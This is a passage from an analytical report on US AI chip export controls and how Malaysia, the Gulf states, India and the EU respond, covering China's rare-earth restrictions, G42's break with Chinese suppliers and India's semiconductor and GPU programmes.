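Commercial data centres that rely on Chinese customers, which The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies as especially exposed, have less choice. They could in theory switch to Ascends, but many Chinese companies rent in Malaysia because they can use Nvidia processors there, and they can rent Ascends at home. If the data centres switched, I would expect some of these companies to stay to serve Southeast Asian users and most of the rest to look for Nvidia chips elsewhere.

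Malaysia has therefore explored an alternative supplier but has not yet given up anything to obtain one, while it has made several concessions to Washington. A signed Huawei contract would be the first solid evidence that US leverage over Malaysia is eroding. Even then, it would matter more whether Malaysia began to refuse American requests that it would previously have granted.

### Rare earths: China replies in kind

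China controls some chokepoints too. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China took a much more effective step by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them.

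Few of the affected manufacturers kept large stocks. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. In July the United States let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied this to China restarting shipments of key materials. China had used its hold on rare earths to loosen US chip controls, but this pressure may not have been decisive on its own, because the administration also had commercial reasons to allow the sales and Nvidia had lobbied hard for them.

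In October 2025 Beijing copied the design of the American foreign direct product rule, applying it to minerals instead of technology. Ten days earlier Washington had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China's new rules would have required a licence for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, which would have affected factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They also called for case-by-case review of sales for making advanced chips. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, the two governments suspended the blacklist extension and China's October rules for a year. China's April licensing requirement stayed in force.

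*Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, concludes that China appears ready to use its chokepoints more often and could impose significant short-term costs. This weakens the case for third countries to treat Chinese chips as a safe alternative. A government that buys Huawei's Ascend chips because Washington is unpredictable would be relying on a state that recently claimed authority over foreign products containing a trace of its minerals.

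It is disputed which side's chokepoint will last longer. China's works faster, because a carmaker without magnets stops production within weeks, while a data centre keeps running on the chips it has. But other countries have rare earth deposits and some refining experience, and the amounts involved are small enough for a government to pay for replacements. In 2025 the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium, two of the restricted metals, at its plant in Malaysia. That July the US Defense Department guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, which owns Molycorp's old mine in California. The guarantee protects MP Materials from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp.

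Other countries will still need years to refine at China's scale, especially for the heavier metals, and China restricts exports of the technology. But Epoch AI does not expect China to match ASML's machines until after 2030, so the American position is probably more durable, provided allies keep cooperating. China needs no such cooperation to cut off supply, because its refineries are on its own territory.

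## The Gulf: American chips in exchange for distance from China

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, but they depend on foreign companies for AI chips. Both did a lot of business with Chinese technology companies. Since 2023 Washington has required licences for advanced chip exports to the region, and has used them to make Gulf companies choose between American and Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* calls the UAE a critical test case for dealing with ambitious countries that want good relations with both the United States and China.

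### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 built its early infrastructure with Chinese partners such as Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Much of its work with Chinese companies was in AI research, according to Fortune (2023).

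In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed licences to sell its best chips to some Middle Eastern customers, and in October a new rule extended the requirement to the whole region. American officials also considered putting G42 on the export blacklist. In December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company had to choose between the United States and China because it could not work with both. Within months G42 said it had sold its Chinese holdings, including its shares in ByteDance.

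Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. The deal came with a binding agreement involving both governments, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

This is a clear case of successful coercion. The break came within months of the licence requirement, G42's chief executive explained it as a forced choice, and replacing working equipment is expensive. But G42 was also getting a large investment, which the Biden administration supported, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Nobody can say whether the threat would have been enough without that investment.

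The break was also less complete than it looked. In July 2024, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *American National Security FOR SALE*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats. Abu Dhabi had moved some Chinese investments out of the company that needed American chips, but it still held them through another firm.

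### What the 2025 agreements promised

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments announced an AI campus that could use 5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and American companies help operate it. Its computing power is reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers.

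The UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. A fifth of them would go to G42. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first large cluster, Stargate UAE, which is to use 1 GW of power. The UAE would host a large amount of computing power, but American companies would control most of it.

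In return the UAE promised to invest heavily in the United States. In March 2025 it had already announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework, worth more than twice the country's annual economic output. The National (2025) also found that a company called G42 USA was registered in Delaware that January. In *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Xiao promised to match in the United States whatever G42 built at home. One visible result is in Minneapolis, where G42's subsidiary Core42 rented 20 megawatts (MW) in a converted office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). That is a tenth of the first stage planned in Abu Dhabi.

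Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and announced a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's xAI.

### Licences and deliveries

The first big licences came only in November 2025, six months after Trump's visit. The Commerce Department reportedly held them back while it pressed the UAE to act on its investment pledges, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

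| | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sought | 100,000 a year | 600,000 over three years |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Known deliveries | A first batch of unknown size by July 2026 | Some from December 2025 |
| Access after July 2026 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Licence still needed |

These licences covered far fewer chips than had been announced, but they were still large by earlier standards. 35,000 GB300s are more than twice the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country over three years, using the rule's measure of processing performance.

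The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 runs its licensed chips inside a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. In February 2026 a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington was using a chokepoint to create a panopticon. The monitoring may have been some way off, though, because in April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

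Construction has been slow too. Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring 200 MW of Stargate UAE into service. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that those 200 MW, 4% of the planned campus, were still expected by the end of the year.

Humain's newest project is also modest. The company plans to install around 27,000 Nvidia processors from late 2026, using up to 84 MW (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of that, so Saudi Arabia will be renting out part of the capacity.

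### The UAE's special treatment from July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into an export group that includes many American allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with operations there, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned companies, still need a licence or separate approval.

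G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by then or apply again. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over computing power and got very little for it, since the UAE made no visible new concession on China or Russia. The claim about lost control seems overstated, because the expiry date lets the Commerce Department keep control over G42, and its bans on certain uses and users still apply. But the exemption for government agencies has no expiry date, so Washington did give up some routine control there.

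Just Security also warned that the old licences had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and that those limits would disappear with the licences. The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap, because its provision on Chinese customers applies to data centres worldwide.

The US could restrict the Gulf's access to chips again. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls. Jensen Huang's resignation also raised doubts about the Gulf's deals with Nvidia. Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who thinks existing deals are safe because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour them too, but with more checks on how customers use the chips.

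### The war with Iran

The July rule was tied to the war with Iran as well as to chip policy. It also eased exports of military equipment and satellites, and its text praises the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

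The war also made the Gulf a riskier place for data centres. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), and hit Amazon in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. The UAE is planning to replace its single huge campus with smaller, dispersed sites, some possibly underground, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan.

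Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100 MW data centre, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. A Just Security article estimates that the war has removed this advantage. It assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computers) and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States.

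The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* is more optimistic. It counts 8–10 GW of planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and argues that Iran failed to scare investors away. Plans are poor evidence for this, because a government can stand by an announced project even as investors put their money elsewhere. An adviser quoted in Bloomberg's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (2026) said that local investors were undeterred but some international ones were waiting to see what happened.

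### Two kinds of hedging

Gulf companies buy from several chip designers. G42 works with AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras as well as Nvidia, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Humain has made agreements with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but they are still exposed to US export controls because all these designers are American.

The same problem affects G42's agreement to install an AI supercomputer in India. Ghosh (2026) is headlined *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*. The project may challenge Microsoft and Amazon, but the machine will use chips from Cerebras, another American company.

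To hedge between states, the Gulf would need suppliers outside American control, and it has kept some. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh in September 2023, when G42 was already under pressure to drop Huawei. Alibaba has run a cloud service there since 2022 through a joint venture, and it opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025. These sites mostly serve ordinary business computing, and they could not replace the planned American clusters because Huawei can spare few AI chips for export.

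Chinese models are a more useful alternative. In 2025 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, installed DeepSeek's model in its own data centre. The same year, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built from Alibaba's open model Qwen and ran on Cerebras chips. K2 Think's use of Qwen suggests that the International Institute for Strategic Studies overstated the break when it found, according to DW, that the UAE severed all AI ties with China in 2023. Because Qwen is open, G42 could use it without a Chinese supplier, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy that a company already has.

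Gulf funds have invested outside the United States too. Aramco's venture capital arm joined a funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. The Emirati fund MGX is backing a data centre near Paris whose main customer is the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. Just Security interprets the French investments as an attempt to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. That may be right for models and quantum computers, but the Paris data centre does not avoid reliance on American chips, since Nvidia is a partner in the project.

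Outside AI, the Gulf states' ties with Beijing remain strong. China is the largest buyer of Saudi oil, and Emirati pilots trained with the Chinese air force in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024. Washington got G42 to change suppliers at the layers of the AI stack it cared about most, but largely left the wider relationship with China alone.

### Chip factories and designers

The UAE's most substantial chip business is older than the export controls. Abu Dhabi took over AMD's factories in 2009 and turned them into GlobalFoundries, whose main shareholder is still the emirate's sovereign fund, Mubadala. The company's factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. It stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes in 2018, so it cannot make processors that compete with Nvidia's best.

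GlobalFoundries is also becoming more closely tied to Washington. It will run two chip plants under a $21 billion deal between the United States and Japan, and the US government will take an additional 4% of its shares (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*). Emirati ownership brings profits and some influence, but it would not let Abu Dhabi maintain chip supplies if Washington objected.

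An advanced chip factory in the UAE would matter more. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had each discussed building there, in projects that could cost over $100 billion. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that TSMC had talked to American officials about an Emirati factory. Neither company is known to have committed to one. Such factories need very large amounts of purified water and many experienced engineers, both scarce in the UAE. Even if TSMC built one, the machines would come from ASML and other foreign suppliers, and TSMC evidently assumed it needed Washington's approval.

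Saudi Arabia has started with chip design, which costs far less than manufacturing. Its National Semiconductor Hub, launched in 2024, aims to attract or create 50 chip design companies by 2030. They would begin with simpler chips and would still depend on foreign design software and factories. In 2024 the kingdom also set up Alat, a state company that planned to invest $100 billion in electronics and other industries by 2030. That May its chief executive, Amit Midha, told Bloomberg that Alat would give up its Chinese partnerships if the United States asked.

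These projects fit the two countries' long-standing efforts to rely less on oil income. Alat's willingness to leave Chinese partners at Washington's request would be hard to explain if fear of an American cut-off were the main motive.

### Is the Gulf locked in, or does it have leverage too?

One interpretation is that the Gulf can no longer easily turn away from the United States. The Next Web points out that each of G42's concessions has earned it only temporary permission, first for removing Huawei, then for accepting monitoring, and perhaps next for selling a majority of the company. American ownership would also extend US control to machines already installed, which an export ban cannot affect. Because Huawei can export so little, G42 has a poor alternative to American chips and can lose a great deal by refusing a US demand.

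The opposite reading is that the Gulf has made itself hard for the United States to cut off. Emirati and Saudi funds own shares in leading American AI companies and may buy more. Regional funds are reportedly discussing whether to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). These investments would do little to soften a cut-off for the Gulf, but they increase the harm it would do to the United States.

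Energy gives the Gulf less counter-leverage than it seemed to in 2025. The Gulf can supply power to American companies that struggle to get enough at home. But the full Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), and the war has made the sites slower and more expensive to build.

Money may have bought influence more directly. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The Senate Democrats suggest that this was part of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and no investigation has found improper conduct. If the payment mattered, the UAE gained influence over the people who control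 the chokepoint without needing an alternative supplier.

Saudi Arabia also promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States and has similar energy resources, but it did not get a licence exemption like the UAE's, so investment alone seems not to have been enough. The UAE's support in the war and its longer record of compliance probably explain why it got one, and personal connections may have helped.

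Both readings can be right, because Washington can still do the Gulf great harm by stopping chip sales but has become less willing to do so. The potential harm grows as the region builds data centres that need regular supplies. The UAE mostly responded by tying itself more closely to the United States and trying to make those ties valuable to Americans, whereas the theory predicts that countries under pressure will build alternatives.

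G42's April 2027 deadline will help show whether Washington or Abu Dhabi has the stronger position. If the company sells control to American investors to keep its chips, Washington will have won its largest concession yet. If the Commerce Department instead extends the approval without a change of ownership, Abu Dhabi's leverage over Washington will look much more convincing.

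## India: past technology denials and the present chip programme

The United States has refused India important technology several times, and Indians still debate the lessons. The best-known refusal came in the late 1980s, when Washington blocked the sale of an advanced Cray supercomputer to India. Popular accounts such as The Better India's treat the computer that Indian engineers then built as a national milestone. India replaced less of what it was denied than these accounts suggest, so the episode is weaker evidence that denial produces substitutes than it first appears.

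### The Cray refusal and the PARAM 8000

The US government feared that India would use a powerful Cray supercomputer to design missiles and warplanes, but it sold India a weaker model, the X-MP, for weather forecasting in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct US security until 1994 and that India could not use it for space or nuclear research.

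In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, its first assignment was to build a machine capable of a billion calculations a second, within three years and for 300 million rupees. C-DAC linked many cheap processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time and passed messages to each other. It delivered a 64-processor version, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the cost at 370 million rupees and the work at 300 person-years, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees.

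The PARAM 8000's processors were transputers from the British company Inmos, which the US embargo did not cover, according to Geospatial World. The machine also needed an ordinary computer to control it, such as a PC or a Sun workstation, both American designs. C-DAC's next two models used processors from Intel and Sun. The current series, PARAM Rudra, has "Indian-designed hardware and software", according to PIB's *India's Emerging Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a government briefing, but it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs.

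By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad, but buyers had to adapt their programs to run on them. A former C-DAC engineer who had joined Cray's parent company told Martin and Raghuram that PARAM had given inexact results on a weather program. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, disputed this. The US government had relaxed its restrictions by then, and even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray.

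Bhatkar believed that the United States now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. That would fit the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which a dominant state gains by discouraging alternatives. But Washington had other reasons to relax its rules, since the Cold War had ended and ordinary processors were getting much faster. Another former C-DAC scientist, C. K. Raju, warned that laboratories with Crays would neglect Indian machines and leave the country exposed to another refusal. He had a point, because Washington restricted exports to about 200 Indian organisations, including Bhabha, after India's nuclear tests in 1998.

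A second refusal took much longer to overcome. In 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke international limits on missile technology, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency and the Russian seller. Russia cancelled the technology transfer in 1993 but still supplied finished engines. India started developing its own version in 1994 and first flew one successfully in January 2014.

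India built the PARAM supercomputer in three years because a British company would sell it the processors, which were the hardest part to make. Developing a cryogenic rocket engine took about twenty years, since India had to learn to make the hardest part itself and the supply of Russian engines probably made the work less urgent. An Indian AI chip could take a similarly short or long time, depending on how much of it India tries to make at home.

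### The India Semiconductor Mission

India has subsidised chip factories since 2007, with little result for years (Firoz, 2026, *India's chip push*). In December 2021 the government approved a much larger programme worth 760 billion rupees, then about $10 billion, and set up the India Semiconductor Mission to run it. In July 2026 it approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, worth 1.275 trillion rupees, or about $13.3 billion. The second budget is 68% larger in rupees but only about a third larger in dollars, which matters because India has to import most chipmaking machines.

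PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, a government announcement, lists 12 approved plants with a combined investment of more than 1.64 trillion rupees. Nine package chips, and the others are a silicon chip factory, a silicon carbide factory and a display factory. By September 2026 five plants were in commercial production: Micron, Kaynes, CG Semi, CDIL and Suchi Semicon (Kumar 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*). All five do assembly and testing, the last stage of chipmaking, where they enclose finished chips in protective cases, connect them and check that they work. Micron is an American company, and CG Semi has Japanese and Thai partners.

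Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial silicon chip factory at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. The India Semiconductor Mission lists the factory's planned capacity as 50,000 wafers a month. Each wafer is a silicon disc on which many chips are made at once. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) reports that ASML is supporting the project and that Intel has a separate partnership with the Tata group.

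Chipmakers label generations of their manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Tata's parent company had said that the Dholera plant would start at 28 nanometres. *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it will start with the much older 90-nanometre process. Tata says it always intended to begin with 55 and 90 nanometres and move to 28 later, according to 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The planned start of commercial production has also moved from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2028.

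Semicon 2.0 offers to pay 40% of the capital costs of further silicon factories. The India Semiconductor Mission requires applicants to own or license a production-ready process. This lowers the risk of an expensive failure, but Indian companies have no modern process of their own, so they will have to license one from abroad.

The government's larger targets look unrealistic. IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026) reports a goal of meeting 75% of domestic chip demand by 2030. One factory making older chips from mid-2028 could not do that, unless the government also counts imported chips that Indian plants package. Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has also described a 20-year roadmap, which seems a more reasonable timescale.

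### Why factories for older chips cannot make AI processors

A newer process fits more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same area. The table shows how large this effect has been across Nvidia's past products, and its last column gives the area that an H100's 80 billion transistors would need at each chip's density.

| Nvidia chip | Process | Transistors | Area | Area for 80 billion transistors |
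|---|---|---|---|---|
| G80 (2006) | 90 nm | 0.68 billion | 484 mm² | about 57,000 mm² |
| GK110 (2012) | 28 nm | 7.1 billion | 561 mm² | about 6,300 mm² |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm class | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |

At 90 nanometres, the circuits of one H100 would cover about four-fifths of a 300-millimetre wafer. At 28 nanometres they would fill seven or eight chips of the largest size that lithography machines normally print. Engineers could spread the work over many chips, as C-DAC did with PARAM, but the system would use far more electricity. A 28-nanometre GK110 server card performed about 4 trillion operations a second on 235 watts, while an H100 performs 989 trillion on 700 watts. The H100 therefore performs over 80 times as many operations per watt, although some of the gain comes from better design and the use of shorter numbers.

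The H100 is no longer the newest generation, and TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips since 2025. Dholera will make other chips, mainly display drivers, power-management chips and simple logic for cars, phones and household electronics. These could keep Indian car factories running through a shortage, but they could not replace Nvidia processors if Washington stopped their sale.

The packaging plants don't give India a domestic source of AI processors either. Micron's plant uses standard methods to package ordinary memory, whereas an AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that TSMC dominates. Semicon 2.0 is meant to attract some of this advanced work.

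### American processors in a national pool

India supports AI computing through a separate programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, roughly $1.1 billion at the current exchange rate. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an estimate that over 40% of the budget goes to computing subsidies. Start-ups and researchers can rent a GPU for about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour.

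India's shared pool had more than 45,000 GPUs in June 2026, according to PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), which lists it under the heading "Sovereign AI Computing Capacity At Scale". Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that fourteen companies won bids to provide the processors, whose makers include Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. The Indian government controls who uses the pool and at what price, but it does not control the supply of processors, because these five makers are American.

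Official figures show surprisingly low usage. By August 2026, 237 projects had used 9.3 million GPU hours, which the whole pool could supply in under nine days. Some processors joined the pool recently, and the companies that own them can also serve other customers. Yet Indian AI companies are struggling to get chips, memory and power, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Adding processors to a national list evidently doesn't guarantee that local companies can use them.

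Sahdev argues that India should spend more on data in its many languages, because competition makes computing cheaper every year without government help. The argument is reasonable about prices, but it doesn't address a cut-off in supply, since falling prices don't help a buyer who cannot get a licence.

### SHAKTI, DHRUV64 and the planned Indian GPU

Indian engineers have designed several working processors. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras developed the SHAKTI family, and C-DAC developed the VEGA family, which includes DHRUV64, a two-core chip announced in December 2025. Both use RISC-V, a set of basic processor instructions that anyone can adopt without a licence, so no company or government can withdraw permission to use it.

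India designs these chips but has relied partly on foreign factories to make them. Intel fabricated an early SHAKTI chip in the United States in 2018, while a government laboratory in Mohali made a later one on a 180-nanometre process. The Malaysian company Silterra made the first of C-DAC's recent RISC-V chips. DHRUV64 runs at 1 GHz, much faster than the Mohali process allows, so a foreign factory almost certainly made it. These are general-purpose processors for uses such as industrial equipment and telecoms, and they could not replace GPUs in AI training. *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the government now plans to sell SHAKTI and VEGA commercially.

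India's own GPU is still a plan. In February 2025 Vaishnaw expected one in three to five years, based on an open or licensed design, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025). In November 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, set a target of about 24 months, or around late 2028, which is within Vaishnaw's original range.

Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch* describes a $200 million C-DAC project to design a 2-nanometre GPU by 2030 and have TSMC make it at half the cost of comparable products. Nvidia spent that much on research and development every six days in its 2025 financial year. C-DAC could probably design a useful processor with the money, but it seems very unlikely to match Nvidia's best in 2030.

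Even if India's design succeeds, the country would be exposed to a cut-off that Taiwan supported, as is any country whose national processor is made by TSMC. The US rule of November 2026 singled out five countries, and India is not one of them. The rule's checks on unapproved chip designers may therefore not matter much to India at present, but Washington could add it to the list. Vaishnaw has also discussed the "sovereign" GPU with Nvidia, according to Storyboard18, but a chip designed with Nvidia's help would do little to reduce India's dependence on American suppliers.

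### From the middle group to Pax Silica

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put India in its middle group and capped the country at around 50,000 H100s over three years. The Indian government's pool alone now has close to that many processors, though some are weaker than H100s. Large foreign cloud companies could also have brought in chips beyond the cap. Being put in the middle group still looked like a demotion, because in 2018 Washington had moved India into a favoured export group with many of its allies.

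India responded by seeking more American hardware. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Washington that February, he and President Trump promised a plan for large-scale AI infrastructure "of U.S. origin" in India. Three months later the administration dropped the rule.

In August 2025 the United States added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian crude. A trade framework in February 2026 removed the tariff, and India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years. The joint statement listed GPUs among the technology products the two countries would trade more. India presumably wanted the GPUs anyway, so we can infer little from this about American leverage over chips. The tariff does show that Washington could put pressure on India in other ways.

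Later that month New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, where 92 countries and organisations adopted a declaration. India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, at the summit. Kerry recounts that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered there to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy".

In Indian foreign policy, strategic autonomy means staying free to work with rival powers. For example, India buys Russian weapons while training with American forces. Kratsios was promoting American AI exports, so he was offering a narrower kind of autonomy, in which a country controls how it uses American technology.

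Indian ministers seem comfortable joining a chip supply chain that the United States and its allies control. In an interview with The Week (2026), Vaishnaw said India had joined the global supply chain as a "trusted partner". In September 2026 Modi said the world needed new and reliable places to make semiconductors. Both were trying to attract foreign companies, and India would gain influence if those companies came to depend on its factories. India's official statements still promise self-reliance, but much of the policy aims to make the country more important within that supply chain.

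### Which fear drove which policy

The dates help to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Indian policy | Likely influences |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | First chip factory subsidies | Industrial policy |
| December 2021 | $10 billion chip programme | Chip shortage, conflict with China, industrial policy |
| March 2024 | IndiaAI Mission | The AI boom, possibly US controls on China |
| February 2025 | Minister forecasts an Indian GPU | Diffusion Rule, release of DeepSeek R1 |
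| July 2026 | Semicon 2.0 | Continuation of the 2021 programme |

The 2021 programme came ten months before the first broad US controls on AI chips, so it cannot have been a reaction to them. The global chip shortage is a much better explanation. In September 2021 Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, expected to build only about 40% of its normal output because it lacked chips. The missing chips were mostly older types, like those Tata plans to make.

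Fear of China also contributed to the chip programme. In June 2020 a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers, and within weeks India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It then required telecoms companies to buy from "trusted sources", which in practice kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. The government used the same phrase about semiconductors when it launched the chip programme. India's usual industrial aims would have justified much of the spending anyway, since the country imports nearly all its chips and expects about 20,000 jobs from Dholera alone.

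The Indian government announced Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its chip programme, in its February 2026 budget. The cabinet approved it in July, a few weeks after Washington blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The programme therefore didn't begin as a response to American coercion, though the block may have strengthened support for it.

The GPU project is the part of India's chip programme most likely to be a reaction to US controls. An unnamed C-DAC official told Outlook Business that an order by President Biden had been a "wake-up call" and that C-DAC had been committed to an Indian GPU ever since. This comes close to evidence of a reaction to the Diffusion Rule, which is otherwise missing.

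This explanation comes from only one official, whose agency benefits from the funding. The official probably meant the Diffusion Rule, but the article describes an executive order that warned of chip restrictions during a conflict, while the rule was a Commerce Department regulation with peacetime caps. DeepSeek had also released R1 two weeks before Vaishnaw's forecast, which gave Indian ministers another reason to announce ambitious AI plans.

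The memory of the Cray refusal may make officials take the risk of another cut-off more seriously. But if that fear dominated Indian policy, I would expect the government to spend much more on replacing foreign AI processors. C-DAC's $200 million is about 1.5% of the Semicon 2.0 budget.

None of this has yet reduced American leverage. India had a British alternative to American processors in 1988, but its main alternative today would be Huawei, which few Indian officials would trust with a national data centre. Indian officials are less wary of Chinese AI models. In January 2025 Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's open model on its own servers.

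American leverage over India's AI has probably grown since 2022, because more Indian companies and laboratories now rely on American GPUs. If Washington stopped sales, India would struggle to replace or add to its processors until at least the end of the decade.

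## The European Union: chip subsidies, home-designed processors and AI data centres

The European Union produces less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). It ought to be better placed than any other third party to build its own supply of AI chips, because it is richer than India, has strong chip research laboratories and is home to ASML, the only maker of the best lithography machines. European governments have tried to raise production and reduce this dependence with subsidies for chip factories, projects to design processors, and plans for very large AI data centres.

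### The 2023 Chips Act and its missed target

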